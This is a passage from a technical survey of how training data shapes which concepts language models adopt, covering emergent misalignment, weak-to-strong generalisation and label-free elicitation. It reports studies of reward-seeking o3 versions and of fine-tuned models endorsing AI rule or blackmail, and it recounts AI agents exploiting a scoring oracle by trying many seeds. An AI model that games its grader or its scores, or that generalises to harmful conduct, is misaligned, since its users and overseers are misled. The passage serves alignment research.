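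*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it starts out rare. A plausible reason is that a habit specific to one task earns no reward in the others, while thinking about the reward can help in all of them. The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. That December, vigji tried to replicate this with Olmo 3 and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

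### Making a bias harmless without removing it

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that models trained to avoid a shortcut represent it more clearly. This is surprising if shortcuts win because they are easy to extract. They studied training methods that use a second, weaker model to detect which examples a shortcut can solve. One method reduces the influence of those examples by giving each example the weight (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weaker model assigns to the correct label and γ sets the strength of the correction.

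They applied debiasing methods to BERT on the same kind of task that McCoy and colleagues had used. Then they trained linear probes to detect whether all the words of one sentence appear in the other, and measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels uncompressed divided by the number needed with the probe. Compression was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 4.8 or 4.9 with the most effective debiasing methods. On cases where word overlap points to the wrong answer, accuracy was 39% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 75% with those methods, so the debiased models relied less on word overlap even though probes could detect it more easily.

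A possible explanation is that a model has to detect word overlap to avoid being misled by it. Whatever the cause, we can't tell from extractability after fine-tuning which concept a model has adopted, although extractability beforehand helps predict it. The result also raises the possibility of later fine-tuning bringing the bias back with little data, but Mendelson and Belinkov measured only how easily a probe could extract it.

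### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is the best-known example of fine-tuning adopting an unintended concept in large models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models sometimes endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics or misogyny when asked about other subjects. Turner and colleagues then found the same effect after fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

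A training set of bad medical answers fits both the concept "give bad medical advice" and the concept "give harmful answers". Only examples from outside medicine could distinguish them, and the set contains none. By Lovering and colleagues' account, the model should adopt whichever concept is easier to extract. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that the broad solution is easier for a model to learn and more stable than misbehaviour confined to one subject. Under the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, this may be because a character that gives harmful advice on one subject but is otherwise decent is less familiar from pretraining than one that is harmful in general.

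Some of the variation in misbehaviour is predictable before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on prompts about many subjects and summarised them as squared projections onto 150 random directions. They then fitted a linear predictor of how harmless the model's answers to those prompts would be after narrow fine-tuning. The predictor explained 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts, and activations from the original pretrained model worked as well as those from the version with safety training. The harmlessness of the pretrained model's own answers also correlated with that of the fine-tuned model's answers, at about 0.3, so some of the pattern goes back to pretraining.

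Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning-rate schedules to avoid the broad solution, but at a similar training loss, none produced a substantially better-behaved model. When they fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted answers caused more. Part of the effect may therefore come from further training weakening earlier safety training, rather than from the model learning a bad character.

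### The effect of pretraining on the spread

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial language to control what a model sees in pretraining (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*). The language has several domains, which stand for subjects such as medicine, and several tasks, which stand for activities such as advising or summarising. Each task has two consistent ways of answering. For example, one might repeat the last step of a sequence and the other the first. The researchers called one way aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful in itself. They pretrained a small model on a mixture of the two, fine-tuned it to give aligned answers everywhere, and then trained it to give misaligned answers for one task in one domain.

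They then varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. On the hardest task, raising the share roughly doubled the rate of misaligned answers in other domains, from about 7% to 15%. Part of that increase could be due to the final training having a stronger effect in the domain it targeted. But the rate in other domains also rose as a fraction of the rate in that domain, from 20% to 37%. On the easiest task, the rate in other domains stayed between 15% and 18% regardless of the share.

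Misalignment generally spread to more domains when the model had learned the task well. Askin and colleagues suggest that the model handles a familiar task with the same computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in all. Its behaviour on a less familiar task may be more specific to each domain, which would leave more room for pretraining to influence the spread. This explanation is tentative, and it is based on a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. In larger models and ordinary English, they confirmed that misalignment spreads more readily to new subjects than to new kinds of task. For example, fine-tuning on bad medical tutoring leads more reliably to bad tutoring about sports than to bad critiques of medical texts.

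Reversing the misalignment was easier than causing it. Fine-tuning on good answers from almost any single combination of subject and task brought the misalignment rate close to zero, even when training on a different task had caused it. The models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction improved models' results on several broader alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but the effect was much weaker in the other models they tried.

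### Is the effect surprising, and is it robust?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation. For 12 combinations of model and training set, they measured before fine-tuning how far the activations for each test prompt were from the average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This figure is somewhat inflated because they averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. Still, the same measure barely predicted the models' answers without the harmful fine-tuning.

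Li and colleagues also present evidence against the idea that all these models adopt one general bad character. When they changed the format of the training data but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into small pieces of code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. In an Olmo model, the misalignment directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of about zero. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, its harmfulness did not depend on the distance from any training set.

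These findings give good reason to doubt that every harmful training set brings out the same concept. But they fit the broader account well, because what a model learns from narrow data should depend on how its activations group that data with other prompts. Distance also explains less than the study's title suggests, since it predicts which prompts will draw the most harmful answers but not why training on harmful answers to medical questions should affect other subjects at all.

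Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to restore its behaviour, and the second round of bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again after the good advice, and much of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared. Length was a rival concept because it distinguished the two datasets just as well as harmfulness did.

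Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, so their results mainly undermine claims about how quickly and permanently good data can reverse it. They used one model and mostly one dataset, and judged the model's behaviour by eight questions. Askin and colleagues' broader recovery results come from several models and many more prompts, but a researcher would need to match the length and style of the good and bad answers to be sure that their content caused the recovery.

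Removing the examples that display an unwanted trait does not reliably prevent it either. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, largely to the model that had written the training responses. Having a different model answer a small set of the prompts removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not. Askin and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on harmless answers from misaligned teachers. The training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 58%. In cases like these, counting the examples that visibly support each concept does not predict what the model will learn.

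## What a few labels, or imperfect ones, can bring out

How many labels it takes to pick out a concept that a model already represents depends largely on the geometry of the model's activations.

### Learning a concept from five examples

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) took an image network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They tested how well a simple learner could use the network's activations to tell apart pairs of new kinds, drawn from 1,000 that were missing from its training data, such as coatis and numbats. The learner averages the activations for its examples of each concept into a prototype, then assigns each new image to the nearer prototype. It was right 98.6% of the time with five examples of each concept and 92.0% with one. With activations from an untrained network, it was right 56%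 of the time with five examples.

Their theory predicts the errors from the shape of the activations, treating those for each concept as a cloud of points around a centre. When the learner has to tell concept a from concept b, its error rate on new examples of a is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio. Leaving out smaller terms, this is

SNR_a = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(D_a·m) + O_b/m + O_a)

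- R_a² and R_b² are the spreads of the two concepts, or roughly the average squared distance of their examples from their centres.
- S is the signal, the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a².
- D_a is the dimension of concept a, roughly the number of directions in which its examples vary.
- O_a and O_b are the overlaps. Each is S times the share of that concept's spread that lies along the line between the two centres.

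Suppose the spreads are equal, S is 0.5, and 2% of each concept's spread lies along the line between the centres, so both overlaps are 0.01. If D_a is 50, one example of each concept gives a ratio of 0.25 / √(0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.25 and an error rate of 10.6%. The table compares this with a concept of lower dimension.

| Examples of each concept | Error if D_a = 50 | Error if D_a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
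| 1 | 10.6% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Unlimited | 0.6% | 0.6% |

In this case, a typical example is farther from its own centre than the two centres are from each other, yet one example of each concept gives almost 90% accuracy. This is because a prototype's random error is unlikely to point the same way as a new example's deviation from the centre when examples vary in many directions. More examples shrink every noise term except O_a, which remains because prototypes ignore the shape of each concept's cloud of examples. A linear probe with enough labels can account for that shape and do better.

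The spreads matter most when there are few examples. If b's spread were only half of a's, the numerator would be zero at m = 1, and the learner would misclassify half of the new examples of a. The prototype of a widely scattered concept tends to be far from everything, including other examples of the concept. Given a single example of each of two flowers, Sorscher and colleagues' learner recognised one 87% of the time and the other only 44%.

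The formula also links few-shot learning to variance. If two classes are equally common and equally spread out, and the difference between them accounts for a share v of the total variance, then S = 4v/(1 − v). In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, v was about 50% for the easy feature and 5% for the hard one, so S was about 4 and 0.2. Variation in the easy feature also makes the hard one difficult to learn from a few examples, because it counts as noise, and noise concentrated in one direction lowers D_a.

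The theory seems to apply beyond pictures of objects. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) reports that it accurately predicts error for abstract rules, and *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies it to the layers of LLaMA-3-8B. The term that matters most varies between systems. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that the distance between centres explained why some areas of the human visual cortex separate concepts better than others, while dimension explained the differences between most layers of artificial networks.

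### Examples in a prompt

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much correct labels matter when a model sees examples only in its prompt, with no change to its weights. They gave models of up to 175 billion parameters 16 examples of a task and replaced the correct labels with random ones. In nearly all cases, performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points. It fell more when the example texts came from an unrelated source (3 to 16 points in most set-ups) or when the labels were random English words (5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself). The results suggest that examples mainly help a model identify a task it can already do, by showing it the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

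A simple calculation shows why random labels might do so little harm, even to a model that is sensitive to labels. Suppose a model reading labelled film reviews starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the reverse, and treats each label as 90% likely to follow whichever meaning applies. Each label that fits the usual meaning then multiplies the odds by 9, and each label that fits the reverse divides them by 9. Sixteen random labels roughly cancel out, but four reversed labels in a row bring the odds down to about 1 to 7.

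Making every label wrong is a better test of whether models use the labels, and Min and colleagues got mixed results when they tried it. MetaICL, a model trained specifically to learn from prompts, kept 92% of the benefit of examples in classification. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

Later work has overturned the stronger claim that labels hardly matter. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels significantly reduced performance on almost every dataset when the examples were similar to the question. In the same year, Wei and colleagues reported that large models could follow reversed labels but small ones could not. Evidence on small models still conflicts. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also concludes that they cannot follow reversed labels, but *Understanding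 In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with just over a billion parameters could.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao (2026) traced how transformers with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels, which they cannot have memorised. As the model reads, attention heads in its middle layers attach the class of each example to the label that follows it. The model can then look up the label for a new sentence's class. Gao found the same parts in models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Within that range, models that followed reversed labels more strongly also suppressed the labels' ordinary meanings more.

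Prompts can teach a new pairing of inputs and labels as well as locate a familiar task, although *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that audio models mostly learned the possible labels and the format from their examples. A model's prior makes up for wrong labels when the intended concept is the obvious one. Otherwise, as with the poems about the sun, the labels have to override that prior.

The geometry of activations also limits what a model can learn from a prompt. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations for sentences from several datasets, including one of everyday moral judgements. They ranked the axes by variance, chose one, and labelled each sentence by which side of the average it fell on along that axis. They then put the labelled sentences in a prompt and asked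 the model to label another. Averaged over eight models, accuracy rose quickly with more examples when the labels came from the 1st, 2nd, 4th or 8th axis. Labels from the 32nd, 128th or 512th axis were much harder to learn, even with hundreds of examples. The leading axes probably also correspond to more meaningful properties, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of variance.

Prototype learning matched the models' answers better than five other simple learning rules did. Other rules would have been more accurate on the same activations, so prompting did not bring out everything that a few hundred labels could.

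Xiong and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the dimension of the two classes rose, with a correlation of −0.87, whereas Sorscher and colleagues found that high dimension helps. This does not necessarily contradict the formula, because the formula describes fixed activations, and Xiong and colleagues measured the final layer while the prompt was changing it. When a model learned the labels, the examples of each class drew closer together and varied in fewer directions. Low dimension may therefore be a result of successful learning here rather than a cause.

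### Labels from a weaker teacher

In the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues studied labels that were plentiful but often wrong. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. They summarised the result as the performance gap recovered:

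PGR = (student − teacher) / (copy trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered over half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size.

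Students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer than smaller ones despite having more capacity to do so. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data was over. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap on reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

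Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method depends on the student's predictions already tending towards the right concept, because it strengthens whatever tendency they have.

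### What wrong labels did to the right concept

In the first of three experiments on salience, Burns and colleagues prompted models with five examples from each of seven language tasks. For the largest models, this was about as accurate on many tasks as fine-tuning on correct labels, so the ability to do those tasks was fairly easy to elicit. Five labels from a weak teacher model gave worse results than five correct ones. That differs from what Min and colleagues found with random labels, perhaps because the teacher's mistakes, unlike random labels, follow a pattern.

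The second experiment tested whether training on weak labels changes how readable the correct answer is. The figures are average accuracies on a subset of the language tasks.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original model, with correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels closed 60% of the gap between the original probe and full fine-tuning, and made the correct answer easier to read along a single direction. The probe was also clearly more accurate than the fine-tuned student's answers, so the student's activations contained better information than its output.

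This may be because the weak labels made the intended concept more salient, as Burns and colleagues suggest. Or training on any related labels may simply move information about the task into the final layer, which pretraining had shaped for predicting the next token. Burns and colleagues probed only that layer, and the original model may have represented the answers just as clearly in an earlier one. The experiment also doesn't show whether the teacher's mistakes became easier to read. If they did, that would be a reason for caution, since Mendelson and Belinkov found that training can make a shortcut more readable while the model relies on it less. The final probe needed correct labels, so this is not yet a way to do without them.

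In the third experiment, Burns and colleagues tried to increase salience without any labels. Before training the student to predict preferences, they trained it to continue the conversations in the preference data, using all the replies regardless of which ones people had preferred. This recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap, even though they gave the comparison model the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, this raised recovery to 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks. Some of the gain may have come from replies written by people or stronger models, from which the student could have learned what good replies look like.

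### Which mistakes a student inherits

A student can outperform its teacher if it cannot reproduce some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the student is linear and can represent the truth f exactly, but cannot represent every possible pattern of errors. The teacher's answers are g = f + e. The error e splits into a part e₁ that the student can represent and a part e₂, at right angles to it, that it cannot. With enough data, the student learns f + e₁, so

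teacher's squared error = |e₁|² + |e₂|²

student's squared error = |e₁|²

The student's gain is |e₂|², which equals the squared difference between its answers and the teacher's. Charikar and colleagues established this link between gain and disagreement in 2024. Xu, Yao and colleagues extended it to a wider range of students in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025).

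A less accurate teacher can produce a better student, because the student doesn't learn errors it cannot represent. If a teacher has a squared error of 5, but 4 of that is in patterns the student cannot represent, the student's error is 1. A teacher with an error of 3 that the student can fully represent passes on all 3. Li and Cai (2026) prove more generally in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that teachers' errors alone don't determine how good their student will be. Even unlimited unlabelled data may not show which teacher to trust, but a limited number of correct labels can. The number needed depends on the directions in which the candidate students differ, not on the full dimension of the activations. These proofs apply only to linear learners, so they cover training a probe but not fine-tuning the whole network.

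A student probably inherits common human mistakes, since a model trained on human writing can represent them. In the experiments with small teachers, the students had never trained on text showing those teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made the results look better than they would with human teachers. Biased data can also make weak-to-strong training fail. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses when this happens and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about.

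### How many samples elicitation might take

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) models how fine-tuning could find a concept that pretraining has only partly located. In the model, an input is a d-dimensional vector x, and the reward is a sum of functions of θ_k·x, where θ_k is the direction for task k. Pretraining has narrowed the target direction θ down to an s-dimensional subspace. A weak teacher with an already fairly precise estimate of θ scores inputs drawn almost entirely from that subspace, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores.

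They prove that about s^(3/2) samples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the size of d. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A random direction in s dimensions has a cosine of about 1/√s with θ. If s is 100, that is 0.1.
2. Each training step with learning rate η multiplies the cosine z by about 1 + cη, where c is a positive number that hardly depends on the dimensions.
3. Growing from 1/√s to nearly 1 therefore takes about ln(s)/(2cη) steps.
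4. A few inputs fall outside the subspace and can push the student in a wrong direction. To keep these pushes under control, the proof needs η to be no larger than about s^(−3/2), so the number of steps is about s^(3/2) times a logarithm.

For s = 100, s^(3/2) is 1,000. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so it describes how the number of labels needed grows with s, and the actual number may differ from 1,000.

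They also ran a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128. Some of the student's neurons reached a cosine of about 0.95 with θ within 10,000 steps, while its neurons for another task kept their direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, with inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, had not found θ after 20 million steps and had pulled many of the other task's neurons towards the target. The theory also suggests why Burns and colleagues' training on conversations helped, since it may have concentrated the student's activations in the relevant subspace.

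Several of the assumptions may not hold for real models. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a two-layer student network with separate neurons for each task, and it covers only the network's first layer. The target reward must also be even, meaning it gives the same value for θ·x and −θ·x. This rules out any quality of which more is always better, which seems to include many of the qualities people want from a chatbot. The assumptions also exclude a concept that is spread over several subspaces or that pretraining never isolated.

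The most important limitation is that Awano and Suzuki assume the teacher's error is at most about 1/√s, and their theorem does not give the student a more precise estimate of θ than that error allows. In their model, the student surpasses its teacher by learning the target while keeping its other abilities. Burns and colleagues' students surpassed their teachers on the target task itself, which this theory doesn't explain.

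### Recent attempts with preferences

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) returned to chat preferences, using an open model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach another with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. After five days and about $18,000, the agents had found a method that recovered 97%.

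Several of the agents' methods use the student's activations or predictions to estimate which weak labels are correct. One that recovered 75% trains on the half of the examples whose weak labels are most predictable from the student's activations and most consistent with the labels of the examples' nearest neighbours. In effect, it removes labels that don't fit the way the student already organises the data. This should work when the teacher's mistakes are scattered across the student's representations, but not when they follow a concept that the student represents well.

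The 97% is probably too optimistic for real oversight. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see scores calculated from correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human judgement. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. The method carried over to checking mathematics and code, but another method that relied heavily on the student's initial predictions failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

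The researchers also tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own data on which replies people find helpful. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The method uses the pretrained model's preference between two replies to correct doubtful labels, and on these comparisons the preference was too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they elicited it poorly, because they only had the model choose A or B with a single token, without reasoning first.

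## What comes out when there are no labels

Labels, even partly wrong ones, help determine which concept a model adopts, and label-free methods remove that influence. The researcher supplies only questions and a prompt, and the method selects answers with some property that true answers should have, such as not contradicting one another. Many concepts produce answers with such properties, so the one that comes out depends mostly on which is most salient in the model, and partly on quirks of the method. This makes label-free methods the most direct test of salience.

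### Contrast-consistent search

A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wanted to recover what a model represents as true even when its output is false. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question:

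1. Write out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and record the model's activations for both versions.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Otherwise the main difference between the two would be the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

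(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, but the second term would then be 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a lower loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss doesn't use correct answers, and it doesn't determine which group of answers is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever choice of the true group gave the higher accuracy.

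Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. CCS often needed little data, and sometimes a single question was enough. An even simpler method was right 70.1% of the time. It uses the first principal component of the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, which is the direction in which those differences vary most. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth tends to be salient in language models.

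### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a dog, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h answers h to every question, and its loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

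The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that it can be linear. A direction for "mentions a dog" isn't enough, because both versions of a question mention the dog, so p⁺ and p⁻ would be equal. The probe needs a direction that separates "dog and Yes" and "no dog and No" from the other two combinations. As with "exactly one of X and Y" earlier, no such direction exists unless the model has computed the combination, and only experiments can show whether models do this.

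Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the label-free methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The principal component mostly separated the prompts by the added word. CCS probes that differed only in their random starting points gave varied results, but a substantial number detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

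In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the answer repeated the word Alice had used. The prompt also told the model that everyone copies Alice's answers, so agreeing with her was a reasonable guess about how the text would continue.

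Another experiment removed the repeated word. In the prompt's examples, Alice identified the topic of each text correctly, except for texts about companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though she had not yet answered. The other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic.

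Burns suggested that a model probably has few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Any of these sets of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency requirements would not exclude them.

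Later work has tried to improve CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the two versions, but the second most salient difference may not be knowledge. It therefore sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates the search as an eigenvalue problem, which can return several directions instead of one. It also confirms an earlier finding that models encode truth in a subspace shared with polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated).

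### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues search for a set of labels instead of a direction. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set D of examples xᵢ with proposed labels yᵢ the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each term, the model predicts one example's label from the other examples and their labels, which are in its prompt. The sum is high if the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises. The weight α is between 20 and 50.

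What counts as a contradiction depends on the task. Two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right, and reply A can't be both better and worse than reply B. Without a rule against contradictions, the search could make the labels perfectly predictable by giving every example the same one. It almost always did so when Wen and colleagues removed the rule from the task of comparing chatbot replies.

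Four claims illustrate the score: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The consistency rule allows four labellings of these claims. One favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code, so neither follows a single idea of harmlessness. Of the other two, the model assigns a higher probability to the one that favours honesty and correct code.

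Trying every labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model considers most likely given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples involved and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks during the search.

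With the published settings, the search accepts a fall of 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at the thousandth. Accepting some bad steps early helps it escape poor labellings.

Wen and colleagues then prompted or fine-tuned Llama models with the labels the search had found. The table compares the resulting accuracies, in percent, with those from other labels and from CCS.

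| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Crowd workers' labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
| Telling facts from misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | – |

On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so their labels could not have taught the ability that the search elicited. The Alpaca result is relevant to human values, which later sections discuss, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM directly to moral judgements.

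ICM's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task. If so, even ICM's mistakes follow a pattern that fits that understanding.

ICM failed on the poems about the sun even though the correct labels are consistent with one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the pairs so that only one poem in each contained the word "sun", and a model with a hundred labelled pairs in its prompt could probably predict the next label. But the search starts from a few random labels, which are unlikely to show the pattern, and the model labels the rest by the standard of poem quality it already has.

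### How much the search contributes

Simpler methods achieve much of what ICM does. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested ICM's ingredients separately on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026). Prompts containing randomly labeled examples closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between prompts with no examples and prompts with many correctly labeled ones. Repeatedly using the model's own predictions as examples, and making them consistent each time, closed 83% to 100%.

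Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. They found that a stray space at the end of the original prompts may have made the model perform worse before elicitation.

A more specific problem with the TruthfulQA result is that its consistency rule uses the answer key. Two answers to a question must receive the same label if the key gives them the same label. One question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. If the model labels London as wrong, the rule also marks Saint Petersburg as wrong, whether or not the model could have labeled it correctly by itself. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, TruthfulQA results became only moderately worse, so this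 leak can't explain most of ICM's success. The GSM8K result is better evidence because the rule there only compares the numerical answers.

The match with correct labels may also depend on using a small dataset. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 percentage points, while their label-free methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. They didn't test ICM at that size. Fine-tuning on correct labels probably improved more because that many labels teach the model something new, which methods that rely on its existing knowledge can't do.

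### Rivals that beat the truth

These datasets were also favourable because truth had no strong rival in them. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues added rivals to GSM8K and tested several methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The methods included CCS, principal components, and a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, in which the model is repeatedly prompted with its own predictions. Some methods also used labels from a much easier task.

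Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when the text mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the two solutions. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, and less than 2 when one was in a different tense.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement is the most salient of the three features. But it is also evidence about the answer, because professors are usually right about school mathematics, whereas exclamation marks are unrelated to whether a sum is correct. A model that is unsure of the answer has reason to follow the professor, so the larger loss may partly reflect a sensible inference.

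The political statements show the same problem without any added text. Nearly every method sorted them by politics even when asked about correctness, though judging the facts may have been too hard for a model of this size. Online comments are a fairer test because the comment alone is enough to judge both toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method that didn't rely on correct labels for this task, except repeated prompting, still matched toxicity about as well as it matched explicitness, or better.

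A label-free method may also give confident answers to questions that have no correct answer. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, and the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. According to a summary of the work, repeated prompting ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

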